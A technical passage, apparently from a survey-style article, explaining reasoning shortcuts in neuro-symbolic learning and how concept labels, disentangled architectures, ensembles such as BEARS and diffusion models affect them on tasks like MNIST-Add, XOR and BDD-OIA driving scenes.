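Rules with more symmetry need more labels. In ordinary Sudoku, any permutation of the nine digits is valid, which gives 362,880 mappings. The lower bound is six labels, but the learner needs eight, because with only seven the remaining two digits could still be swapped. The eighth label also settles the ninth digit by elimination. XOR needs only one label, since labelling a single bit rules out the flipped mapping.

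Takemura and colleagues suggest asking next about the group to which the remaining mappings give the largest number of different names. This strategy, a form of *uncertainty sampling*, needs at most *k* questions and never more than the number of groups in dispute. However, a developer may be able to list only some of the valid mappings. The bounds also assume that the network has sorted the images correctly, because they treat each answer as a label for a whole group of images.

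In *active learning*, the developer applies the same idea to a trained model by finding the concepts it is least certain about and asking a person to label them. An ordinary predictor's confidence is unreliable for this purpose, because these models tend to be very confident even about concepts they have wrong. The overview reports that active learning works better and needs fewer annotations with uncertainty estimates designed to reveal shortcuts, such as those based on disagreement between several extractors. In the driving task, such extractors might agree about green lights but not about pedestrians and red lights, so an annotator could skip the green lights.

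Some ambiguities may not be worth resolving. The type of obstacle on the road, for example, might never affect what the car does. Marconato and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating the labels on high-stakes concepts, such as pedestrians and red lights.

### Foundation models as annotators

Some developers get their concept labels from *vision-language models*, large pre-trained models that process images and text. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, studied concept bottleneck models trained on such labels and concluded that vision-language models were not yet an accurate substitute for expert annotators. The resulting models had less accurate concepts. Depending on the data set, the concepts were also more entangled with each other and leaked more unintended information.

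These results are from April 2025. Vision-language models have improved considerably since then, so the gap is probably smaller now. The August 2026 overview still warns that foundation models can get even basic concepts wrong and add a lot of noise to training.

Whether such errors lead to reasoning shortcuts depends on the kind of error as well as how often they occur. If the annotating model misses 10% of pedestrians at random, the concept loss is lowest when the extractor gives a visible pedestrian a probability of 0.9, so the extractor's most likely reading is still correct.

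Systematic errors are worse. If the annotating model always overlooks pedestrians at red lights, its labels still satisfy the rule for stopping. Without concept labels, the extractor could have learned the same misreading, but its loss would have equalled that of the correct reading. The faulty labels give the misreading a lower loss, so training now favours a shortcut that was previously one of many possibilities.

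A developer can catch some errors automatically by discarding annotations that contradict the task label, such as an annotation with neither a pedestrian nor a red light for a frame labelled "stop". This check misses errors that are consistent with the rules. Debole and colleagues suggest taking the annotating model's confidence into account and collecting manual labels for poorly annotated concepts. In the driving task, people would need to check only the frames labelled "stop", because "go" already implies that there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light.

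## How does the architecture limit which shortcuts can be learned?

Concept labels penalise misreadings that the extractor could otherwise learn. A developer can also choose an extractor that cannot represent those misreadings, which removes them from the sum in the counting formula before any labels are used. This approach needs no annotations, but the developer needs a way to give each part of the network its own part of the input.

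### Separate networks and shared networks

An extractor is *disentangled* if each predicted concept depends only on the true concept of the same name. Marconato and colleagues wrote this condition in 2023 as

$$p(C \mid G) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(C_j \mid G_j)$$

A deterministic remapping then splits into one function per concept, α(*g*) = (α₁(*g*₁), …, αₖ(*g*ₖ)). *Parameter sharing* also requires these functions to be the same, because one network processes every input. This makes sense for two digits, but not for a red light and a pedestrian, which look nothing alike and need different detectors.

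For two digits, an unrestricted extractor has 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ possible remappings. Two separate networks have 10²⁰, and one shared network has 10¹⁰.

Disentanglement differs from the independence assumption, under which a model multiplies its concept probabilities. A network can multiply these probabilities and still use the whole image to compute each one.

The driving rule shows how much disentanglement can achieve. Leaving aside the green light, let *r* be the function that reads red lights and *p* the function that reads pedestrians, with 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". The labels are right if

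$$r(g_{\text{red}}) \lor p(g_{\text{ped}}) = g_{\text{red}} \lor g_{\text{ped}}$$

- A frame with neither has the label "go", so *r*(0) = 0 and *p*(0) = 0.
- A frame with only a red light has the label "stop". Since *p*(0) = 0, the red-light reader has to supply the reason, so *r*(1) = 1.
- A frame with only a pedestrian has the label "stop" too, so *p*(1) = 1 by the same argument.

Only the identity mapping fits, so all 26 shortcuts of the unrestricted extractor disappear. An extractor can mistake pedestrians for red lights only if its red-light output has access to the rest of the scene, because that output must react to pedestrians.

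The argument also depends on whether the developer or training decides which concept each output depends on. If each output can depend on only one true concept but training chooses which one, the extractor can swap the two concepts and still get every label right. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues give this swap as an example of a remapping that fits the driving rule. The developer therefore has to connect the pedestrian output to the pedestrian's part of the image, as well as keep the outputs separate.

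The following table gives the number of deterministic shortcuts when every combination of concepts occurs in training.

| Rule | One network reads everything | Separate network for each concept | One shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if red light or pedestrian | 26 | 0 | not applicable |
| Same rule, with the green light included | 186,623 | 3 | not applicable |
| XOR of three bits | 65,535 | 3 | 0 |
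| Sum of two digits | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the sum of two digits is odd | about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ | about 2 × 10¹⁴ | 19,531,249 |

Disentanglement prevents a model from confusing one concept with another, but the model can still rename the values of a single concept. The green light never affects the label, so the module that reads it can output the opposite value, always output "present", or always output "absent". These are the three shortcuts in the second row.

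Using the same network for both digits in a sum can rule out a shortcut when the digits do not cover the full range. If the images show only the digits 1 to 8, two separate networks can add one to every first digit and subtract one from every second digit without changing the sum. A shared network cannot do this, because it would have to shift the same digit both up and down.

### Complete data, with and without disentanglement

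In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested how architecture affects reasoning shortcuts, using two tasks whose training data contained every combination of concepts. One was the XOR of three bits, where the network received the true bits as input, so unclear images could not cause errors. The other was MNIST-Add with 42,000 training examples. The unrestricted extractor saw both digits as one wide image, while the disentangled extractor processed each digit separately with the same network.

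Since reasoning shortcuts are optimal solutions, the experimenters considered only models close to the optimum. For each type of model, they trained with different random seeds until 30 models had a likelihood of at least 0.95. The table shows the percentage of these models that had learned a shortcut.

| Task | Extractor | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
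| Three-bit XOR | Unrestricted | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Three-bit XOR | Disentangled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST-Add | Unrestricted | 96.7 | 82.9 | 100 |
| MNIST-Add | Disentangled | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(82.9% cannot come from exactly 30 models, though 29 out of 35 would give it.) Selecting near-optimal models rules out poor training as an explanation for the shortcuts, but it also means the percentages don't show how often training succeeds with either architecture.

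The zeros for XOR look wrong at first, because under two-bit XOR even a shared network can flip every bit without changing a label. But this task has three bits, and flipping all three changes the label. For instance, 000 has the label 0 and 111 has the label 1. The paper's appendix makes the argument with two equations, in which a single function *h* reads all three bits:

$$h(0) \oplus h(0) \oplus h(0) = 0 \qquad\qquad h(0) \oplus h(0) \oplus h(1) = 1$$

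Two equal bits cancel out under XOR, so the first equation gives *h*(0) = 0 and the second gives *h*(1) = 1. Swapping 0 and 1 remains a possible shortcut exactly when the number of bits is even.

Disentanglement, which the paper credits for this result, would not have been enough on its own. Three separate networks could flip any two bits and leave the third unchanged, which preserves every label. These are the three shortcuts in the earlier table, and parameter sharing removes them. In MNIST-Add, by contrast, even separate networks would have no shortcuts if they reached the exact optimum.

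### Bounding the concept error with repeated inputs

Real training stops short of the optimum, so a developer also needs to know how many concept errors a small label error can hide. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, answered this for a single classifier that reads all *k* inputs of an example. Their condition on the rules considers only examples in which all the inputs have the same value. Writing β\* for the function from concepts to labels, they call the rules *unambiguous* if

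$$\beta^*(c, \dots, c) \neq \beta^*(c', \dots, c') \quad \text{whenever } c \neq c'$$

Repeated values matter because a guarantee that holds for every possible data set must also hold for one that contains only copies of a single image. If the classifier misreads that image, it makes the same mistake *k* times in every example. The labels reveal the mistake only if *k* copies of the wrong value give a different answer from *k* copies of the right one.

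Sums meet the condition because *k* copies of *c* add up to *kc*, which is different for every *c*. Products of digits and three-bit XOR also meet it. Two-bit XOR does not, since 00 and 11 both have the label 0.

The proof that this condition limits the concept error is short. Let *E*ᵢⱼ be the probability that an image shows the value *i* and the classifier reads it as *j*. The concept error *e* is the sum of all the *E*ᵢⱼ with *i* ≠ *j*. The images in an example are independent draws, so the probability that all *k* of them show *i* and the classifier reads them all as *j* is *E*ᵢⱼᵏ. Every such example gets a wrong label, so the label error ℓ satisfies

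$$\ell \;\geq\; \sum_{i \neq j} E_{ij}^{\,k} \;\geq\; \frac{e^k}{\big(n(n-1)\big)^{k-1}}$$

where *n* is the number of concept values. The second step holds because, for a given *e*, the sum of the *k*-th powers is smallest when the errors are spread evenly over all *n*(*n* − 1) kinds of mistake. Rearranging gives

$$e \;\leq\; \big(n(n-1)\big)^{(k-1)/k}\; \ell^{\,1/k}$$

The concept error therefore goes to zero with the label error, but only as fast as the label error's *k*-th root. For *k* = 2, this is the square-root bound that the same three researchers used in their later work on rare digits. The guarantee weakens quickly as *k* grows. With ten digit classes, to guarantee at most 10% concept error, a model may get only one label in 9,000 wrong when each example has two digits, and only one in 8.1 million when each has three.

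Sums allow a much tighter bound, because changing any single digit always changes the total. With two digits per example, the classifier misreads exactly one of them with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), and the sum is then always wrong. If the label error is 1%, then 2*e*(1 − *e*) ≤ 0.01, so *e* is either below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%. The square-root bound only limits the concept error to 95%, but that rules out the upper range, so the concept error is at most about 0.5%. Wang and colleagues proved in general that the concept error shrinks in proportion to the label error when the rules are unambiguous and the label always changes with one of the inputs. Products don't have this second property, because if one digit is zero, the product is zero whatever the other digits are.

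The number of training examples that guarantees a concept error below ε differs in the same way. Apart from logarithmic terms and a constant, it grows with

$$\frac{n^{2k-2}}{\varepsilon^k} \ \text{ for unambiguous rules in general, and} \quad \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ for sums}$$

With ten digits and ε = 10%, each additional input multiplies the general figure by 1,000 but barely changes the figure for sums. Experiments by Wang and colleagues fit the better rate for sums. Their digit classifiers, trained on weighted sums with known weights, were over 98% accurate even with ten digits per example.

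In the worst case, ambiguous rules let a classifier get every label right and every concept wrong. *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) points out that this rules out a guarantee of learning the right concepts, but individual runs can still learn them. Ambiguous rules also don't imply that a given data set has shortcuts. For example, subtraction is ambiguous because *c* − *c* is 0 for every digit *c*. But if all digit pairs occur in training, a network shared by both digits must satisfy *h*(9) − *h*(0) = 9. It must therefore read 9 as 9 and 0 as 0, and the differences from 0 then determine every other digit.

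Without parameter sharing, unambiguous rules are not enough for the guarantee. Wang and colleagues give the example of one classifier that receives only images of 1s and another that receives only images of 7s. If the first labels its images 7 and the second labels its images 1, every sum is still 8. Their theorem for several classifiers therefore also assumes that none of them can be completely wrong, which a small set of labelled examples can ensure with high probability.

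That theorem also covers concepts of different kinds, such as two handwritten digits and an image of a plus or times sign. The condition fails in this example because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2, so a data set containing only 2s would not distinguish the two signs. The condition holds if the digits start at 3.

### Missing combinations

The proof assumes that digits are drawn independently, so any digit in the data is sometimes paired with itself. Selection bias can break this assumption. In MNIST-EvenOdd, no digit is paired with itself, so the label errors that the proof relies on never arise, even though the rule is still addition.

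The even digits in that data set form the chain 0–6–4–8–2 and the odd ones the chain 5–1–9–3–7. A shared network can read each chain in six ways, which makes 36 readings in total. One is correct, and the other 35 match the number of shortcuts that Takemura and colleagues' verifier found. (The appendix of the 2023 paper counts seven readings per chain, or 49 in total, but a seventh reading would push a digit out of range.) An extractor that reads both digits at once could interpret the same 16 training pairs in about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ ways. Sharing the network excludes nearly all of these, but the models tested on this data set used a shared network and still misread almost every digit without further help.

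The addition half of MNIST-AddMul has three sums: 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3. Marconato and colleagues show that a network reading each digit separately has only two solutions, the correct one and a shortcut that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. Even with only one shortcut available, the model with the semantic loss still misread the digits while getting nearly every sum right.

Under the driving rule, a disentangled extractor trained only on roads closed to pedestrians has one shortcut, compared with 47 for an unrestricted extractor. The labels determine *r*(0), *r*(1) and *p*(0), but no frame determines *p*(1), so the extractor might never detect a pedestrian, and the car might not stop for one.

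Sharing one network across both digits does reduce the number of added examples needed to close such gaps. Adding 4 + 4 = 8 and 9 + 9 = 18 to MNIST-EvenOdd would then remove all 35 shortcuts, because each sum fixes one digit and the chain fixes the other four. For an extractor that reads both digits at once, the same two sums would determine nothing about the other 16 pairs.

### Scenes whose objects must first be found

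MNIST-Add supplies each digit as a separate image, but a BDD-OIA street scene is a single image, so its objects must be located before separate networks can process them. According to Marconato and colleagues, applying disentanglement to BDD-OIA requires either true bounding boxes, which are seldom available, or the output of detectors such as YOLO and Fast R-CNN, which can add noise to training.

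When the detector misses an object, the frame's label may have no visible cause. For example, 1,000 frames might consist of 500 empty frames, 450 with only a red light and 50 with only a pedestrian. If the detector misses a random tenth of the pedestrians, the separate readers receive 505 frames that look empty, five of which are labelled "stop". The readers do best by giving "stop" a probability of about 1% in these frames, which they can do by slightly raising the probability of a red light, a pedestrian or both. Random misses at this rate therefore cause a little uncertainty, but they don't make the extractor confuse the two concepts.

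The 2026 overview describes architectural disentanglement as processing each object separately, which stops a model from attributing one object's properties to another. But finding the objects does not separate the concepts within each one, because the network that processes an object has access to all its properties.

Reading each property with a separate function rules out most of the shortcuts available to a shared network in CLE4EVR, where the model decides whether two objects have the same colour, shape and material. Ignoring size, each object has one of 12 combinations of properties. Suppose a shared network reads one object at a time and training covers every pair of combinations. The network gets every label right as long as it describes different combinations differently, which it can do in 12! = 479,001,600 ways. For instance, it can report colour as material and material as colour.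 If a separate function reads each property, only the 24 ways of renaming values within a property remain, such as swapping red and blue.

Neither kind of separation can remove those last renamings, because the rule depends only on whether values are the same. Kandinsky has the same problem, since its rule also compares shapes and colours between objects, and Marconato and colleagues report that disentanglement did not prevent all shortcuts there.

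*Object-centric encoders* learn to divide an image into one representation per object, usually without bounding boxes. Even if such an encoder divided every CLE4EVR scene perfectly, it would separate only the objects, so the 479 million solutions would remain unless something also separated the properties.

A pretrained network doesn't make an extractor disentangled either. In their 2023 experiments on BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues used features from a Faster R-CNN detector already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs and on driving scenes. A new network then predicted all 21 concepts together, and each output could draw on any of the 2,048 features, so the red-light output could still react to pedestrians. The appendix gives the number of deterministic solutions as a product, which comes to about 10⁹⁰³. DeepProbLog's concept score in this set-up was the 39.4 out of 100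 reported earlier, even though the detector had learned to find objects in traffic.

There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether better detectors or encoders solve this problem. The August 2026 overview lists no test of disentanglement as a remedy on BDD-OIA. It does describe a success in a much simpler setting, a game in which an agent collects shapes on a grid. A 2019 system by Badreddine and Spranger and a 2025 system by Amador and Gierasimczuk both divide the image into 25 patches, one per grid cell, and classify each patch separately. Neither system has reasoning shortcuts, but the patches may not be the only reason. The 2019 system also uses pretrained shape detectors, and the 2025 system uses knowledge of how the game works. Fixed patches also work only because every shape in the game stays inside its cell, and pedestrians in driving scenes do not stay inside fixed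 cells.

Foundation models might supply better-separated features. Marconato and colleagues think, but do not show, that a model probably has to represent colour and shape separately to match huge numbers of images with their captions. They also cite evidence for caution, such as Stein and colleagues' 2025 finding that models prompted to produce both concepts and a program could reach high accuracy with symbols that did not match the input. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

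Even if the pretrained model's features are perfectly separated, a new network that predicts all the concepts from all the features and trains only on task labels can recombine them into the same shortcuts. A developer can prevent this by using the pretrained model's own outputs for "pedestrian" and "red light" as the concepts and keeping them fixed. The developer then relies on the concept labels someone else gave that model's training data, and has to check that they mean the same thing on the road.

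## Which of the possible shortcuts does training end in?

The solution a training run reaches, and how confident the trained model is in it, depend on the number of possible shortcuts and also on the extractor's initial weights, how the extractor expresses uncertainty, and the optimiser.

### Why a product of probabilities has to commit

Most neuro-symbolic predictors make the independence assumption and multiply their concept probabilities:

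$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(c_i \mid x)$$

Treating the concepts as independent given the input keeps the computation manageable, because *k* yes-or-no concepts then need only *k* probabilities instead of one for each of the 2ᵏ concept vectors. However, the extractor then cannot represent some kinds of uncertainty.

The XOR task has already supplied an example: a product cannot give even odds to the correct reading and the flip without also giving probability to 00 and 11. For an image of a 1 and a 0, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the first and second bits are 1. A product then gives the correct label the probability

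$$p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2$$

The label's probability equals 1 only when one bit is certainly 1 and the other certainly 0. To get from one of these optima to the other, *p*₁ has to pass through 0.5, where the label's probability is 0.5 whatever *p*₂ is. A model that has reached one optimum would therefore have to predict the label much less well before it could switch to the other.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, showed how general this is. Their example is a traffic light whose red and green lights are never on together. A product satisfies this rule with certainty only if it gives at least one of the lights a probability of zero. It therefore cannot be undecided between "only red" and "only green".

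A product distribution satisfies a rule with certainty exactly when the concepts it is certain about are enough to guarantee the rule. Logicians call such a partial assignment an *implicant*. In MNIST-Add, only a complete pair of digits guarantees a sum, so the label 9 has ten separate optima, one for each pair. If the extractor can represent any distribution over pairs, the optima form a single connected set that contains every mixture of the ten. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that the independence assumption makes extractors overconfident and the loss harder to optimise. However, this analysis describes the optima in terms of probabilities, and a neural network's weights can make optimisation difficult in other ways.

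### What the critics dispute

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Faronius and Dos Martires, 2025) disputes the cause of the overconfidence. It points out that the 2024 analysis used only examples that satisfy the rule, whereas the usual training loss also covers examples that violate it.

The experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, where a 1 stood for a light that is on and a 0 for one that is off. One network read the red light and another the green light, and the label recorded only whether the pair obeyed the rule. When the training data included both pairs that obeyed the rule and pairs that violated it, the networks learned to read each light correctly, even though the model multiplied their probabilities. Without the violations, the model reported both lights as off for every input, even when both were on.

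The counting formula explains the difference. If all four combinations occur, two separate networks have no shortcuts. The label for "both on" fits only one concept vector, so each network must read a 1 as on, and the mixed pairs then force each to read a 0 as off. If the violations are missing, eight readings fit, and seven of them are shortcuts, including "always off". So Faronius and Dos Martires are right that independence did not cause the failure in this example. But we cannot tell from a task without shortcuts whether independence does harm when shortcuts exist.

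They also question whether the assumption limits what a model can express, since DeepProbLog is a complete programming language that can represent any distribution. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, reply that this requires adding random variables to the program. In the XOR task, a programmer could add a hidden coin that selects either the correct reading or the flip. Both bits are certain once the coin's value is known, and averaging over the coin gives even odds between the two readings, which a plain product cannot express. Benchmarks with fixed programs normally have no such variables.

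Their main reply is an experiment on XOR, which does have a shortcut. They trained a shared network 20 times with different random seeds. All 20 models learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. Those 11 were as confident as the nine that read the digits correctly.

They also proved a limit on how a product distribution can represent uncertainty between several solutions. The solutions map each true concept vector to a set of vectors. A product distribution can spread its probability over exactly this set only if some concepts are fixed and the others can take every combination of values.

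Unlike pedestrians and red lights, the idle green light in the driving rule meets this condition, so an extractor can give it a probability of one half without affecting the label. If a frame shows only a pedestrian, the readings that fit the label are "only a pedestrian", "only a red light" and "both". A product distribution could give a red light probability 1 and a pedestrian a probability between 0 and 1, but it cannot cover all three readings without also giving some probability to "neither".

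### How a small initial lead decides the outcome

The XOR result looks like a coin toss, and a short calculation shows why. Let *p*₁ now be the probability that the shared network reads an image of a 1 as 1, and *p*₀ the probability that it reads an image of a 0 as 1. Write *u* = 2*p*₁ − 1 and *v* = 2*p*₀ − 1, so that both are zero for an undecided network. If all four pairs are equally common, the average log-likelihood is

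$$\tfrac12\log\tfrac{1-uv}{2} + \tfrac14\log\tfrac{1+u^2}{2} + \tfrac14\log\tfrac{1+v^2}{2} \;\approx\; -\log 2 + \tfrac14 (u-v)^2$$

where the approximation holds near the start of training. The likelihood rises as *u* and *v* move apart, in whichever direction. If the untrained network happens to give 1s a slightly higher value than 0s, training widens this gap until the network reads both correctly. If it happens to give 0s the higher value, training widens that gap instead and ends in the flip. When training adjusts these two probabilities directly and in small steps, it never crosses from one side to the other.

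The earlier softmax example, in which training favoured the reading that was already more probable, illustrates the *winner-take-all* theorem by Zombori and colleagues, which Faronius and Dos Martires restate. If two outputs *m* and *n* both fit the label, one training step raises the ratio *p*(*m*)/*p*(*n*) exactly when *m* is already more probable than *n*. The proof covers a network with a single linear layer, but experiments show a similar effect in deeper networks. The random initial weights determine which of the outputs that fit the label starts with the highest probability, and that output tends to end up with nearly all of it.

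### Why models tend to merge concepts

Training often maps different kinds of input to the same output, which causes concept collapse. If the initial leads were independent for each kind of input, training would often map them to different outputs.

Faronius and Dos Martires also trained a single network that read both lights together and had four outputs, one for each combination. The three permitted combinations have the same label, so any of the 3³ = 27 ways to assign them to the three permitted outputs fits the label. Only three of the 27 send all three combinations to the same output. Yet over 20 runs, one output dominated for all three combinations. This is probably because an untrained network gives similar outputs for all its inputs, so the same output starts with the highest probability for each combination and winner-take-all then strengthens it.

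The rerun by van Krieken and colleagues fits this explanation. Their 20 runs got 69% of the individual lights right on average. This is between the about 75% that such a network gets right if it labels every permitted pair "both off" and the about 63% if it labels them all "only red" or all "only green".

Merging also occurs when a network reads each digit separately. Besides the intended solution, MNIST-Half has the two shortcuts described earlier, each of which merges two digits and gets only the 0s and 1s right. If each training pair is equally common in both orders, 0s and 1s make up 6 of every 14 digits, or 42.9%. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepProbLog's average concept accuracy over ten runs was 42.8%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, so apparently no run found the intended solution. If the three solutions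 were equally likely, the probability of this would be (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%.

The number of shortcuts therefore poorly predicts how likely training is to end in one. On XOR, training reached each of the two solutions about equally often, whereas on MNIST-Half it did not find the one solution that distinguishes all the digits. In many tasks, training would often merge concepts even if it picked solutions at random. Of the 16 solutions for an unrestricted extractor on two-bit XOR, 12 merge at least two concept vectors, and on MNIST-EvenOdd, 34 of the 36 digit labelings possible with a shared network give two digits the same label.

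### A loss that asks for doubt

An extractor that can express doubt may still not do so, because the label loss doesn't reward it. Van Krieken and colleagues tried a different objective in their XOR study. If *n*ᵧ concept vectors fit the label *y*, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{c\,:\,\beta^*(c)=y} \log\big(n_y\, p(c \mid x)\big)$$

It is zero only when each of these vectors has probability 1/*n*ᵧ. The table compares this "even-spread" loss with the label loss on XOR, which has a shortcut, and on the traffic light, which has none for separate readers. The joint model has one output per combination. The sequential model predicts the first digit, then the second given the first. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when predictions are grouped by confidence, so a model that is always certain and right half the time scores 50. All figures are percentages.

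| Extractor | Loss | XOR: concept accuracy | XOR: calibration error | Traffic light: concept accuracy | Traffic light: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Label | 45.0 | 55.0 | 99.9 | 0.2 |
| Joint | Label | 53.6 | 45.0 | 69.3 | 29.7 |
| Joint | Even-spread | 45.6 | 6.6 | 75.7 | 0.8 |
| Sequential | Label | 45.0 | 55.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Sequential | Even-spread | 51.0 | 10.2 | 88.8 | 15.0 |

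All the models in the table got more than 99% of the labels right. An independent extractor with the even-spread loss got 51.5% right on XOR, because its loss is lowest when it gives every bit a probability of 50% regardless of the image.

When trained on the label loss, the sequential model, which drops the independence assumption, was as confident on XOR as the independent model and wrong as often. This supports part of the critics' case, since the assumption is not the only source of overconfidence. It also shows that, to avoid overconfidence, a model needs both an extractor that can represent uncertainty and an objective that rewards it.

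The even-spread loss lowers accuracy when the data are enough to identify the concepts. On the traffic light, where they are, it cut the sequential model's concept accuracy from 99.9% to 88.8% because it pushes the model toward equal odds for all three permitted combinations. The joint model's low calibration error of 0.8 is weak evidence that it learned the concepts. A model that gives each light a one-in-three chance of being on, whichever permitted pair it sees, has confidence that matches the average frequency, but it has not learned to read either light.

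### BEARS

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, express doubt with several extractors. Each extractor can commit to one solution, but training pushes them towards different ones. The extractors are trained in turn, and the *t*-th one maximises

$$\log p_t(y \mid x; K) + \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t(C \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac1t\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(C \mid x)\Big) + \gamma_2\, H\big[p_t(C \mid x)\big]$$

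The first term rewards correct labels. The second rewards an extractor for differing from the average of the ensemble so far. For the second extractor, this term is zero if the two extractors agree completely and log 2, about 0.69, if they never both give probability to the same concept vector. The third term rewards uncertainty within a single extractor. The two γs are weights.

In the driving task, one extractor might label every pedestrian and every red light as a red light, and another might label them all as pedestrians. Averaging their predictions splits the probability between the two concepts but still gives a probability of 1 that the car must stop. This is possible even if each extractor computes joint probabilities by multiplying its concept probabilities, because an average of such products need not be a product itself.

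On MNIST-Half, BEARS lowered the calibration error of the concepts from 69% to 37% for DeepProbLog, from 71% to 38% for the semantic loss and from 70% to 36% for Logic Tensor Networks, averaged over five runs. An ordinary ensemble, whose members differ without regard to the rules, only reached between 64% and 69%. (A model that is always certain and 43% accurate should have an error of 57%, so these figures are more useful for comparing methods than as absolute values.)

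On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog's error fell from 84% to 58% over all concepts together, and from 75% to 14% for the concepts that decide between moving forward and stopping. The ensembles had five to ten members, and training time grows in proportion to the number of members. A developer can use the ensembles to see which concepts to distrust. On Kandinsky, labelling the least certain objects raised concept accuracy above 90% after 50 requests, compared with about 75% when the objects were chosen with a single DeepProbLog model.

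BEARS reveals shortcuts but does not remove them. On MNIST-Half, the ensemble's concept accuracy stayed at about 43%, as it would if its members had learned only the two shortcuts. Given a 2, such an ensemble splits its probability between 3 and 4 and assigns none to 2. In theory, a large enough ensemble covers every solution, but that may take as many members as there are solutions, and nothing guarantees that training finds the intended one.

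The uncertainty can also be broader than necessary. Marconato and colleagues report that BEARS was uncertain about every digit except 0, and they regard this uncertainty as correct. But if the same network reads each digit separately, the sum 0 + 1 = 1 also determines the digit 1.

### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

Diffusion models need only one network. In training, the method hides some of the concepts, and the network learns to predict them from the image and the visible concepts. To make a prediction, it starts with every concept hidden and reveals them gradually. For an image of a 1 and a 0 in the XOR task, it might first sample 1 or 0 for the first bit with equal probability, then use that value to set the second bit to the opposite. Each step multiplies probabilities as usual, but the final distribution puts half the probability on (1, 0), half on (0, 1), and none on (0, 0) or (1,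 1).

The true concepts are unknown, so the method draws a concept vector *c* from the model's own predictions, restricted to vectors that fit the label. Call this restricted distribution *q*. The method then hides each concept with probability *t*, which gives the partly hidden vector *c*ᵗ. With the schedule that van Krieken and colleagues used, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\frac1t\sum_i \log p(c_i \mid c^t, x) \;-\; \sum_j \log p(y_j \mid c^t, x; K)\Big] - H\big[q(C \mid x, y)\big]$$

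The first sum runs over the hidden concepts and rewards recovering them. The second rewards correct labels. The final term rewards a wide spread over the vectors that fit the label, which the label loss alone doesn't do. Calculating this spread exactly takes too much computation, so the experiments used two approximations. One measures the spread only over vectors that fit the label, and the other over all vectors.

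The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent. For BDD-OIA, the label and concept columns are F1 scores. BEARS is applied to DeepProbLog.

| Benchmark | Method | Labels | Concepts | Calibration error | Labels, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | DeepProbLog | 98.2 | 42.8 | 69.4 | 5.8 |
| MNIST-Half | BEARS | 99.2 | 43.3 | 36.8 | 6.3 |
| MNIST-Half | Diffusion, all vectors | 99.1 | 79.4 | 37.9 | 10.9 |
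| MNIST-Half | Diffusion, fitting vectors | 99.1 | 71.2 | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 70.8 | 0.4 | 81.0 | 7.3 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | BEARS | 92.0 | 0.5 | 28.8 | 1.6 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Diffusion, all vectors | 97.5 | 0.4 | 20.9 | 0.0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Diffusion, fitting vectors | 98.3 | 20.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 63.7 | 10.4 | 38.9 | not measured |
| BDD-OIA | BEARS | 60.8 | 19.3 | 16.0 | not measured |
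| BDD-OIA | Diffusion, all vectors | 61.7 | 18.5 | 18.9 | not measured |

On the digit tasks, the version that measures the spread over fitting vectors had by far the best calibration. On real driving scenes, only the other version was practical, and BEARS slightly outperformed it on concepts and calibration.

Diffusion models don't remove shortcuts either, even though concept accuracy rose on the digit tasks. The training labels still fit the same readings. On MNIST-EvenOdd, each digit has six possible readings, so a model that gave them equal probability would be right about 17% of the time, close to the 20.3% in the table. The same calculation gives 62% for MNIST-Half. The two versions scored 71.2% and 79.4% there, so they favoured the intended reading, although nothing in the loss favours that reading. On new combinations, the diffusion models still got most sums wrong on MNIST-Half and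 almost all sums wrong on MNIST-EvenOdd.

A third method adjusts a trained model without retraining it. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, average the model's predictions over a group *G* of renamings that leave every label unchanged:

$$\bar p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} p(g^{-1}\cdot c \mid x)$$

For XOR, *G* contains the flip and the renaming that changes nothing. If a model is certain of (1, 0), the average gives half the probability to (1, 0) and half to (0, 1), and the label stays the same. On MNIST tasks, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf found that averaging was better calibrated than an ensemble trained for diversity. However, every renaming in the group must be reversible, and merging two concepts is not, so the method cannot represent either of the shortcuts in MNIST-Half.

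### Errors on single images

A model that has learned the intended concepts still misreads some images, and the rules determine which of these errors leave the predicted label correct. Xu measured this on sums and products of two digits, with ten random seeds per task. The same network read both digits and was trained on 6,000 random pairs without digit labels. Xu then tested each model on the same 2,000 pairs, 20 for each combination of digits.

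On sums, there were no cases among the 20,000 test results where the model misread a digit but still gave the correct label. On products, there were 94, all with a true product of zero. In 66 of these, the model recognised the zero but misread the other digit as a different non-zero digit. In 26, it misread the other digit as a second zero. In the remaining two, both digits were zeros and the model misread one.

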